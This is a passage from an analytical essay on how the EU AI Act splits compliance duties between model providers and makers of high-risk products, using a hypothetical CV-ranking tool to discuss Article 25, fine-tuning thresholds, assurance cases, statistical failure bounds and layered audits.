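The dependence is greatest for training data, although its extent varies with how one reads Article 10. As reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the article requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, in view of the system's purpose. If the requirement covers the data used to train the original model, the maker must vouch for a vast collection of text that it has never seen and that nobody assembled with recruitment in mind.

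Schnurr leans towards this broad reading and proposes that suppliers pass on information about all three kinds of data. Punzi and colleagues ask mainly about testing data, presumably because the maker in their example trains nothing. Article 10(6) gives this focus some support, since it limits the duty to testing data when a system is developed without training techniques. But a language model is a product of training, even if another company trained it.

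The narrow reading is more workable, because a duty to vouch for data that the supplier will not disclose would either keep makers off the market or encourage them to sign statements they cannot support. But under the narrow reading, nobody has to check whether the original data suits recruitment. Under either reading, a maker that fine-tunes the model must govern the data it used for fine-tuning.

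Documentation raises a milder version of the same problem. Annex IV requires the maker's technical file to explain how it used and integrated pre-trained components from other companies, which the maker can do. The file must also describe the training methods and data where relevant, but a maker using a closed model can do little more than attach whatever its supplier has published. Annex XII does not fill the gap, because it omits design choices and evaluation results.

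The maker must keep its logs for at least six months, but only those under its control, so it does not break the rules by lacking the model provider's logs. Without them, it may be unable to work out why the tool gave an applicant a strange score in March and a normal one in April.

One possible reason is that the model changed. A provider can update a model behind an API without any change to the maker's own software, but Article 15 requires the tool to perform consistently throughout its life. An update that affects the tool's compliance, and that the maker did not plan for in its conformity assessment, can amount to a "substantial modification" and require a new assessment. The maker can reduce this risk by using a fixed version of the model, rerunning its tests after each change, and negotiating advance notice. A model with open weights avoids unannounced updates and, as Punzi and colleagues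 note, permits deeper analysis of which features of a CV drive the score, but open weights do not disclose the training data.

However well the maker tests its tool, it still depends on the model provider for information about incidents. If the tool unlawfully rejects applicants because of their sex, the maker must report the serious incident and investigate it. Article 73 obliges the maker to cooperate with the authorities but, as Schnurr observes, places no equivalent duty on others in the supply chain. The model provider may be the only one who knows that three other hiring products have failed in the same way. Any obligation on the provider to tell the maker would have to come from Article 25.

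### The maker assesses itself

No outside body has to check the CV tool before it goes on sale. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, currently involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. Article 43 prescribes "internal control" for a hiring tool, which means the maker does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, compares its documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the tool. It must keep this documentation available to the authorities for ten years.

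Medical devices and other regulated products follow the assessment procedures in their own legislation, which often involve a notified body. The Digital Omnibus confirmed that if the product law permits another route, a manufacturer does not have to use a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI.

Self-assessment is cheaper and faster, and few outside assessors yet have experience with language models. However, self-assessment makes the maker's lack of information more serious. An independent assessor might reject a supplier's brochure as evidence about training data, while a maker under commercial pressure would probably accept it more readily. A national authority will see the file only if it asks for it.

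### The same model in a lower-risk product

If another company uses the same model for an app that helps people write their CVs, the app would normally fall outside Annex III because it serves applicants, not recruiters. The company must tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and support AI literacy among its staff. But the Act does not require the company to test the app for accuracy or bias, set thresholds in advance, keep a technical file or monitor results.

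The app could still do harm. If the model gives weaker advice to people writing in their second language, they may miss out on interviews without learning why. Schnurr notes that general market surveillance rules apply to AI systems in every risk category, and that a provider must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe its system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. But a provider that never tests for bias is unlikely to find such a reason. Discrimination and consumer law may also apply, but usually only after someone has suffered harm.

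For products like this one, tests of the underlying model may be the only tests anyone runs. The Act's chapter on model providers does not require those tests to cover ordinary bias either.

### What Article 25 lets a company demand

Article 25 is the Act's main provision for dealing with missing information. The amended text, available in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, contains two separate duties to help.

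An employer might use a general chat assistant to rank its applicants instead of buying the CV tool. By giving the assistant a high-risk purpose, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the duties described above. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk tool or substantially modifies one. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new provider.

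The Digital Omnibus spelled out what cooperation includes. Where relevant, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. This is very close to what the maker of the CV tool needs. But the original provider has none of these duties if it has "clearly specified" that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

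Because of that exception, the new list may have little effect on general chat assistants. Under the draft guidelines of May 2026, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the same materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A provider that excludes high-risk uses thoroughly will therefore owe no cooperation. Otherwise, its system is already high-risk, and the rule on changed purposes covers only systems that were not high-risk before. If the final guidelines keep this approach, the list will mainly help companies that rebrand or modify high-risk tools, or that repurpose narrower products.

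In any event, paragraph 2 does not fit the CV tool. It binds the company that first sold "the AI system", and the maker of the CV tool bought only a model. A maker whose supplier bundled the model with filters, a prompt and an interface could argue that it had bought a system. On the ordinary meaning of the words, a customer with plain API access has to rely on paragraph 4:

| | Paragraph 2 | Paragraph 4 |
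|---|---|---|
| Who must help | The first provider of an AI system | A supplier of a system, model, tool, service, component or process |
| Does it cover a company that sells only a model? | No, on its wording | Yes |
| What the supplier owes | Necessary information, access and assistance, including the three listed items | Whatever the parties' written agreement specifies as necessary for compliance |
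| Can the supplier opt out by ruling out high-risk use? | Yes | The text contains no such exception |
| Free and open-source suppliers | No special exception | Exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model |

Paragraph 4 requires the maker and its supplier to specify in writing the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply fully with the Act. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might provide. This clarified the law more than it extended it, because the exception for open-source suppliers already did not apply to general-purpose models, which implied that the duty covered them.

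The paragraph is broader than paragraph 2 but much vaguer. It does not mention failure modes or testing access, so the maker has to persuade its supplier that these are necessary. A start-up that spends a few hundred euros a month on API calls will probably have to accept a large developer's standard contract, and may not notice that information is missing until it tries to complete its technical file.

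#### Can a model provider refuse?

Schnurr reads paragraph 4 as allowing a supplier to decline requests for more than the maker needs to meet a specific duty. He suggests that the more an input shapes the risks of the final system, the more its supplier should disclose. This is a sensible test, and it favours the maker of the CV tool, because the model does the ranking. It would give the same maker a much weaker claim against the company that hosts its website.

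Schnurr also recommends that suppliers be able to rule out high-risk use under paragraph 4, for example in their terms of service. Such a declaration would not protect a supplier that had marketed its model for recruitment or otherwise knew of the use and accepted it. The concern behind this is reasonable, because an agent might call a web search service while running, and the service's operator could not sensibly sign an agreement with every high-risk system that uses it. Suppliers that find their duties unclear or excessive might also stay away from high-risk markets, including medicine, where AI could do a lot of good.

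The proposal is doubtful as an interpretation of the current text, though, because legislators amended both paragraphs in the same law and put an opt-out only in paragraph 2. Schnurr was writing for the think tank CERRE in June 2026, before the amendment became law, in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE states that these companies bear no responsibility for the content. A model provider can still refuse to deal with makers of high-risk systems altogether. But it should not be able to accept a hiring company as a customer, knowing what that company sells, and then rely on a clause in its terms to avoid helping.

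Trade secrets give suppliers another reason to withhold information. Article 25(5) protects them, but it refers to paragraphs 2 and 3 and omits paragraph 4. This looks like a drafting error, since paragraph 3 concerns product manufacturers and has little to do with sharing information. Recital 88 addresses the omission by stating that suppliers should not have to compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets. Schnurr proposes a practical compromise in which suppliers publish general facts, share test results under a confidentiality agreement, and show the most sensitive material only to an authority or a trusted third party. The Act does not yet provide a clear basis for giving information to an authority instead of the customer.

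#### When the maker has no contract with the developer

Many companies reach a model through a cloud service that hosts models from several developers. The maker of the CV tool then has a contract with the cloud company and perhaps none with the developer. Paragraph 4 on its face calls for an agreement between the maker and each supplier, which may be impossible if the maker does not know who they all are. Schnurr prefers a chain, in which the maker asks the cloud company and the cloud company asks the developer. This matches how companies buy software, but paragraph 4 barely covers what the developer owes the cloud company, and a request can go no further than the first contract that omits the duty.

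Open-weight models raise a similar difficulty. Paragraph 4 covers their developers despite the open-source exception, but a maker may have downloaded the weights under a public licence without contacting the developer.

The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues reported in 2026 that it had not yet done so. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* sets out the Commission's plans for that year, including guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, substantial modification and the high-risk requirements. Makers need all three well before December 2027, because they are choosing models and signing contracts now.

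### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

A company that adapts a general-purpose model may have duties for the model as well as for its product. Under the indicative test in the Commission's 2025 guidelines on model providers, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

Customers often do not know that original figure. If they cannot estimate it either, the guidelines substitute one third of the relevant legal threshold. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models, so the substitutes are about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP respectively.

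Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near these amounts. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose the maker of the CV tool fine-tunes all 70 billion parameters of a model on 100 million tokens of job descriptions and anonymised CVs:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰ parameters) × (10⁸ tokens) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is about 80,000 times less than one third of 10²⁵, and nearly 800 times less than the lower substitute threshold. To reach the higher threshold with the same model, the company would have to train on about 8 trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet the test.

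Below the threshold, the original developer keeps its duties for the original model. The maker of the CV tool has no duties under the chapter on models, but must still ensure the finished tool complies with Articles 9 to 15, including the data rules, which cover its fine-tuning set. If it fine-tunes the same model for the CV-writing app, the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply either, so nobody has to test the effects of the fine-tuning.

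Above the threshold, the company takes on the ordinary duties of a model provider, though only for its modification. If the modified model poses systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and meet the upper-tier duties.

The one-third test is easy to apply and spares thousands of small companies from duties designed for large developers. But it measures the compute used to modify a model rather than the effect of the modification. A short training run that removes a model's safeguards could matter more than a long one that teaches it Finnish employment law. Whether small modifications have large effects is an empirical question, and the test doesn't require evidence of what a particular modification did.

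### What the employer must do

The employer must follow the maker's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. If it suspects a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the maker. Article 86 may entitle a rejected applicant to a clear explanation of the tool's role in the decision.

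Article 14 requires the maker to design the tool so that recruiters can understand its limits, avoid trusting it automatically, and overrule it. This oversight is useful only if recruiters have enough time to exercise it. The employer decides how long they have to read the rejected CVs, and neither the model provider nor the maker can control that.

Some employers must also assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. A city council using the tool to hire social workers would need an assessment, but an ordinary private company using it to hire accountants would not. The assessment describes how and how often the organisation will use the tool, who may be affected, the likely harms, the oversight arrangements and the plan if something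 goes wrong.

The Digital Omnibus allows an organisation to refer to relevant parts of its data protection assessment instead of repeating them. The AI Office must also provide a questionnaire, and *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invited comments on a draft. The questionnaire will help organisations ask the right questions, but many of the answers have to come from the maker's instructions. If the maker never learned that the model performs poorly in Hungarian, the council and its applicants won't find out from the assessment.

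### Which authority is in charge

Under Article 75, a national authority supervises the CV tool if its maker is independent of the model's developer. The AI Office supervises it if the maker is the developer or a company in the same group. The European Union added the provision on corporate groups in 2026. National authorities still supervise employers outside the group in both cases.

The AI Office is also responsible for AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. A CV-ranking feature on a sufficiently large professional network would come under the AI Office, while an identical tool from a small independent company would not. National authorities remain responsible for AI related to regulated products such as medical devices, and for systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, even when one company made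 both the model and the system. They also remain responsible for some systems provided by law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions.

The arrangement for a single company is sensible, because one authority can follow a fault from the product back to the model. For the independent CV tool, a national authority that needs information about the model to complete its investigation may ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to provide what it considers relevant. This helps the authority understand the fault, and it can order the maker to fix or withdraw the tool. But if the cause is an ordinary bias in the model, and the developer has met its own documentation duties, there is no obvious power to make the developer correct it. Authorities may therefore have to order the same repair from a dozen makers.

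### Who should carry the burden?

The Act gives the heaviest everyday duties to the company that knows what the product is for. This is the right starting point, since the model's developer cannot test products that do not yet exist. Gardhouse and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents, whose risks may emerge only once a company connects the model to particular tools and deploys it.

They also note that this argument has a limit, because some problems, such as a model's tendency to reproduce personal data from its training, are cheaper and more reliable to fix in the model. Asking every downstream company to build its own safeguard duplicates work and means some will do it badly. They cite US software companies that passed responsibility for risks to users who had little control over those risks.

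Punzi and colleagues, citing Ebers and Vargas Penagos (2025), *Upstream, downstream, and in between*, argue that even proportionate protection of trade secrets may leave the maker of a system built on the model without the technical information needed to demonstrate compliance. The maker is still legally responsible.

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) consider a different risk, that companies may give a model new dangerous abilities or remove its safeguards when they modify it. Rules that bind only the original developer could then fail. But downstream developers are numerous and varied, and regulating all of them directly would be hard to enforce and could stifle innovation. They expect that original developers will need duties to reduce the risks of later modification, for instance by restricting what customers can change. They would add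 direct duties for downstream developers where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would instead change the test for who becomes a provider by combining a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the modification introduces or increases risk. This would cover modifications that remove a safeguard using little computing power, which the one-third test misses. The disadvantage is that companies would be less certain whether they had become providers. A company can calculate a computing figure such as 4.2 × 10¹⁹ in a minute, but it may need a specialist to judge whether its fine-tuning has increased a risk.

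The combined approach is worth that burden for dangerous abilities, provided that companies making routine changes can quickly establish that they are not covered. Treating every company that fine-tunes a model as a model provider would do little about hiring bias. The maker of the CV tool already has to test the finished product, where any bias would affect applicants. Its main problem is a lack of information, which more paperwork about its own small modification would not provide.

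The better remedy for the CV tool is to make paragraph 4 of Article 25 as specific as paragraph 2. Providers that knowingly supply models for high-risk products should disclose known limitations and failure modes, give notice of updates, and allow targeted testing. The AI Office could add these items to its voluntary model contract terms without waiting for another amendment. Large developers could still refuse the terms, but a small customer could at least cite an official text when asking for more than the standard contract.

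## What it would take to assure a model with many uses

Even if the model provider shared all its test results, the maker of the CV tool would still have to work out what they implied about its own product. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power set out this kind of reasoning in an assurance case, a document that states a claim about a system and gives the evidence and argument for it. When the claim is about safety, they usually call the document a safety case.

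A safety case must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", according to the definition used in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A general-purpose model has no single application or operating environment, so its provider must assume some typical uses or make a narrower claim.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about a particular thing that is either true or false, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define it. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. A developer could put together the following case for a model:

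| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On English-language CVs for office jobs, this version of the model gives men and women scores that differ by less than one point in 100 on average |
| Evidence | Scores for 3,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the first name, with a record of the version, prompt and settings |
| Argument | The names signal sex to the model, the pairs resemble real applications, and the tested version is the one on sale, so the measured difference is a fair estimate |
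| Possible objections | The names may also signal age or ethnic origin, and an average near zero could hide opposite biases in nursing and engineering |

It is easy to leave the argument out of an assurance case. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI template that goes directly from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning to connect the two. A reader of such a case cannot tell why the tests should be enough to establish the claim.

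The case in the table covers only conditions the developer chose. Only the maker of the CV tool can argue that its own prompt, database and vacancies do not change the result.

The boundary of a case therefore matters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends stating what is inside the assured system, what belongs to its environment, what is out of scope, and how the system may change while the claim still applies. The boundary can also move. *AI Safety* (2026) points out that a system with its own assurance can become a component of a larger one. In principle, the model provider's case could then be part of the CV tool's case.

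This works only for claims that make sense for a component. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) observes that safety is meaningful mainly for a whole system, but that components have measurable properties that affect safety, such as a sensor's accuracy. The score difference in the table is one such property.

Some tasks, such as ranking applicants, have no agreed standard of correctness. Lee and colleagues note that developers in such cases often argue by comparison, for example that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. For hiring, the comparison would be with human recruiters. This is a reasonable minimum, but a tool no worse than one recruiter could still make the same mistakes for many more employers.

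Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that safety cases for advanced AI rely too heavily on tests at release. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one step in showing this. Feakins and colleagues base their criticism on a reading of the literature and do not show that cases built on release tests are wrong more often. But the criticism is relevant here, because a maker that receives only final scores cannot tell how the provider responded to early signs of bias.

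### How engineers assure parts for unknown products

The car industry has a procedure for parts whose makers do not know which vehicle the parts will go into. Its safety standard, ISO 26262, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, illustrates the procedure with a software component that moves a lifting arm to a set position and that a manufacturer wants to reuse in two construction machines.

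The supplier first assumes the facts it would normally get from the vehicle's design, including the possible hazards and the equipment the component will connect to. It derives safety requirements from these assumptions, then builds and tests the component against those requirements. The integrator, meaning the company that puts the component into a vehicle, later checks whether the assumptions hold there. If one does not, the integrator can redesign the vehicle, add software that converts the signals, or modify or replace the component.

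The testing company Intertek (2026) lists the documents that go with such a part, including assumptions about its use and environment, safety analyses, and a safety manual that explains how the car maker must integrate, configure and test it. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, also describes the manual as containing constraints and required activities. Annex XII of the AI Act requires neither a safety analysis nor a statement of the conditions under which any test result holds.

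The procedure is difficult even in cars. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe an electric motor on which one of them advised. A car might have one motor for each wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors for the rear wheels only. Analysing all the possible layouts was more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor has layouts, so its provider cannot analyse them all and has to choose which assumptions to support.

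The standard also needed additions for AI. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommended allowing machine learning only in individual components, and basing safety requirements on whether engineers can specify what the software should do. ISO, the international standards body, published a separate specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024 (ISO, 2024). It may help a company that puts a model into a car, but it does not cover a model used in hiring.

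### A contract between the model and its surroundings

Šljivo and colleagues express the arrangement between supplier and integrator as a contract in which the component guarantees G if its surroundings satisfy an assumption A. The supplier provides evidence that G holds whenever A does, and the integrator provides evidence that its product satisfies A. Together they can conclude that G holds in the product, even though neither has seen the whole design. If the product does not satisfy A, the component may still work, but the supplier's evidence no longer shows that it will.

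When the evidence comes from tests, Šljivo and colleagues have the supplier write the test conditions into the assumptions. This is the most useful idea in the method for language models, because it turns a test score into a conditional statement that another company can check. A provider could offer contracts such as these:

| Assumption (A) | Guarantee (G) | Can the maker of the CV tool verify A? |
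|---|---|---|
| The maker uses a fixed version and keeps each request below the maximum length | The service returns an answer in the requested format | Yes, with ordinary software |
| The CVs are in English and for office jobs, and the maker uses the prompt and settings from the test | Changing a male first name to a female one alters the score by less than one point in 100 on average | Partly, by comparing its applicants' CVs with the test set |
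| Nobody fine-tunes the model or gives it tools that were absent from the test | The model cannot complete a specified set of hacking tasks | Yes, for its own product |
| None | The model never discriminates | There is nothing to verify, and no test could support the guarantee |

The provider faces a trade-off in writing assumption A. A narrow assumption makes the guarantee easier to support but excludes most products. For example, if it requires the provider's test prompt, few makers will meet it, because their own prompt is a large part of what they add. A broad assumption includes more products, but the provider can then promise very little.

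Šljivo and colleagues address part of this problem by separating strong contracts, which must hold in every use of the component, from weak ones, which apply only in particular configurations. A model provider could offer a short strong contract on formats and versions, and separate weak contracts for common uses such as recruitment or translation. Writing these contracts would take more work than publishing one set of scores, but the provider could start with the uses it advertises.

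Software can monitor some contracts while a product is running. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must respond once a customer asks for a refund. The monitor records the obligation as open until the agent responds. A similar monitor could check that the CV tool sends every rejected application to a recruiter, because a program can recognise that event, but it could not check that the ranking is fair.

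Language models also fail some of the time, so most useful guarantees have to include a failure rate. Combining such guarantees is still an open research problem. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) calls for stronger theories of how uncertainty passes from one component to the next and of how to renew assurance after a model update.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

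Suppose a provider runs 3,000 tests and finds no failures. Let *p* be the model's true failure rate on the kind of request in the test, and *n* the number of tests. If the tests are independent random samples, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 3,000 tests, the bound is about 0.1%. The true rate could be zero, but the tests cannot rule out a rate of nearly 0.1%, which would mean about 1,000 failures in a million requests.

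| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million requests that the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 100 |
| 3,000,000 | About 0.0001% | About 1 |

These figures assume that the tests are independent and that the tester can recognise a failure. Testing 3,000 versions of the same CV would provide much less information than testing 3,000 different CVs.

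A failure rate of 0.1% might be acceptable for a CV tool, especially if recruiters make more mistakes, but the figure is an average over the whole test. Suppose that 30 of the test's 3,000 questions concern hiring, and the model fails three of them but nothing else. The provider can truthfully report a failure rate of 0.1%, but the model fails 10% of the time in the CV tool, where every request concerns hiring.

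A result with no failures would not help the provider much either. If the model passed all 30 hiring questions, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in hiring would still be about 9.5%. To support a bound of 0.1% for each of 50 uses, the provider would need 3,000 tests per use without a failure, or 150,000 in all.

There is a simple way to express how far an average can mislead. Let *k* be the largest factor by which any kind of request is more common in the product than in the test. Provided the model behaves in the same way on each kind of request, the following holds:

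failure rate in the product ≤ *k* × failure rate in the test

Hiring makes up 1% of the test and 100% of the CV tool's requests, so *k* is 100, and a rate of 0.1% in the test could be as high as 10% in the product. If the provider publishes results for each use, the tool's maker can use the figure for hiring instead of this loose bound.

Neither the average nor the breakdown helps with a request that the test did not include. If the test contained no Hungarian CVs, *k* has no upper limit for a tool that reads them, and the test puts no bound on the failure rate. The same problem affects almost every product in a less obvious way. The maker's system prompt goes into the model along with each CV, so strictly speaking none of the tool's inputs appeared in the provider's test. To use the test, the maker has to assume that its prompt makes little difference, and that assumption needs to be checked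 by experiment. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a bound for the original model does not automatically apply to the new one.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that testing alone is not enough where people need very high confidence. Engineers normally get the remaining confidence from understanding how a critical component works inside. Nobody yet understands a large language model to that standard, so their 2025 position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, recommends treating the AI parts of a system as untrusted and checking them from outside while the system runs. For example, the CV tool could check for bias by scoring each CV twice with different names and alerting the recruiter if the scores differ.

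A check that caught 99% of failures would cut the failure rate from 1,000 in a million to 10 in a million. But if the check is a second copy of the same model, it might miss the errors the first copy made, which engineers call a common mode failure. The maker should therefore make the check as different from the model as is practical and measure how often the two fail together.

### Claims that transfer more easily

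Some claims about a model are more likely than others to remain true when the model is used in a different product. McDermid and colleagues describe arguments that developers of advanced models have adapted from safety engineering. An inability argument is that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent the outcome, and a trustworthiness argument is that the model would not cause it even if it could.

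Evidence that a model cannot do something transfers best from tests to products, at least in principle, because the test can be more demanding than most products will be. If skilled testers with plenty of time and good software cannot get a model to carry out a complex cyberattack, a customer using it in a plain chat window is unlikely to get it to do so by accident. Results on accuracy and fairness do not transfer in this way, because a product can be harder for the model than the test was, or different from it. A model that ranks accountants well may rank nurses badly, and even thorough testing on accountants will not reveal this.

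However, an inability claim depends on assumptions about the tools available to the model. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) lists the changes that other components make to a model's behaviour. Some components, such as filters, restrict it, and some only change the format of the model's answers. Others add information or abilities, such as a database that the model can search or software that it can operate. A model that cannot remember a software vulnerability may be able to look it up, and one that calculates badly may be able to run a program. A sound inability claim therefore has to name the tools, time and expertise that the testers used, and the provider has to revisit it when better tools appear. The claim also depends on the testers' skill, since they may have failed to bring out an ability that the model has.

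As models improve, providers also become less able to claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. Once it can, its provider has to rely on control or trustworthiness instead. Safeguards outside the model may disappear when another company builds the product, and fine-tuning may weaken those inside it. The most transferable kind of claim is therefore least likely to be true of the most capable models, where assurance matters most.

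Known failures are often more useful to downstream companies than good scores. If the provider finds that its model reveals personal data from its training, every company that builds on the model has reason to check its own product for the problem, although a filter may prevent it there. These companies learn much less when the provider finds no such failure.

### Is safety a property of the model?

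In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can determine whether AI is safe by examining a model alone. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks people into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write all such emails would have to refuse ordinary ones too.

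The argument is convincing for abilities that are harmless in most settings. It also fits the CV tool, where the same ranking might be acceptable as one suggestion to a careful recruiter but not as an automatic rejection. But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They also accept exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce whatever the user intends.

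Inability claims also limit the argument. If a model cannot plan and carry out a cyberattack with any tools available to its users, every product built on it is safer in this respect. Narayanan and Kapoor do not really deny this, since they recommend adversarial testing as an early warning of what new models enable attackers to do. They doubted that text from a model would remove the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, because an attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill. They were judging the models of early 2024, and a model that gave better practical help would change that judgement.

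Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that safety measures sometimes belong in the model and sometimes in the system or its setting, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. Cullen is right, but the best place to fix a problem may not be where one can tell whether a product is safe. Even where a bias is easier to fix in the model, each maker would still have to test whether its own tool treats applicants fairly.

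Bloomfield and Rushby go further than Narayanan and Kapoor. They think making systems safe by aligning opaque models (training them to behave as people intend) is intractable, and they want regulation to target deployed systems. Their approach suits the CV tool, whose maker can add checks and limit what the model does. It is weaker where people can use a powerful model directly, or download the weights and remove any checks, because no responsible maker is then in a position to build the safer system.

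The most defensible view is that safety is a property of a system in use, and that the case for it often needs facts about the model. A model-level evaluation can establish some of those facts but cannot replace the rest of the case, even if that would give companies the clear limit to their responsibility that they want.

### Audits in layers

Several proposals divide the work by examining an AI product at more than one level. *Auditing large language models* (2024), by Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, proposes auditing the organisation that develops a model, the model before its release, and the applications that other companies build on it. Each audit is meant to inform the others, so that an application auditor can use the model auditor's findings.

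Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide the work according to where harm appears. They start with the capabilities of the AI system, then study people interacting with it, and finally look at its effects on society and institutions. For the CV tool, the two proposals lead to different questions:

| Proposal | Layer | A question about the CV tool |
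|---|---|---|
| Mökander and colleagues | Governance | Does the model's developer have a sound process for finding and correcting bias? |
| Mökander and colleagues | Model | Does the model score paired CVs alike? |
| Mökander and colleagues | Application | Does the finished tool rank real applicants fairly? |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Capability | Can the tool identify the relevant experience in a CV? |
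| Weidinger and colleagues | Human interaction | Do recruiters notice and correct its mistakes? |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Systemic impact | Do the same people get rejected everywhere because many employers use the same model? |

The question about systemic impact is the hardest to assign, because answering it requires data from many employers, and no company in the chain has that data. A rejection rate that looks harmless in one company could exclude some applicants from a whole occupation. *Trustworthiness of GPAI* (2024), by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, warns of this kind of spread, in which a model can become a single point of failure for countless products.

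#### When the parts interact

Neumann and Singh argue that audits can still miss how components interact. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The software retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a separate service classifies the situation as a crisis. A language model then writes a response to that crisis, and the passing remark ends up as a formal report. Auditors might find each component acceptable by itself and still miss the escalation.

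This is a serious problem for contracts, which work best when each component has a clear job. Neumann and Singh compare many AI supply chains to a blended soup, in which nobody can pick out the ingredient that tastes wrong. They expect agents to make the problem worse, because agents choose tools while running and an integrator can't check the assumptions of a tool it did not select. But their chatbot is an illustration, and they accept that some components can still be separated. The CV tool has a fairly fixed sequence of steps, so its maker could record what each step receives and produces, and trace an odd score back through the steps.

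#### Concentrating on the application

Because most customers cannot inspect a developer or its model, Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, proposes trusting no component in advance and concentrating on the application. An auditor would first probe the model through ordinary conversation and increasingly determined attacks, and rate the problems by severity. A harmful answer to an innocent question would count as worse than one that took an elaborate trick to obtain. The auditor would then test the application with knowledge of its users, rules and industry, to turn these general severity ratings into an estimate of actual risk.

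The maker of the CV tool can follow this advice without the model provider's cooperation, but dozens of makers would have to discover the same flaw separately. Pinacho-Davidson also proposes a digitally signed report for each important answer, listing the sources and components involved. A signature can show that nobody altered the report later, but not that its explanation matches what happened inside the model.

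The layers are most useful when findings from one are used in the others. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) offers a framework for this, based on a safety case for the whole system, that applies to both narrow AI and general-purpose models. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) build on it for companies that put closed models into safety-critical products. So far, both are methods for organising evidence that a maker still has to obtain.

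### Acceptable risk is not the same as trustworthiness

An assurance case must also state how much risk is acceptable, and the Act leaves much of that judgement to companies. Article 9 requires the maker of a high-risk system to reduce risks until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) object that the EU treats acceptable risk as if it were trustworthiness. After reviewing research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, they concluded that the Act's idea of trust is too simple. People might distrust a system that meets the legal requirements, or trust one that does not deserve it.

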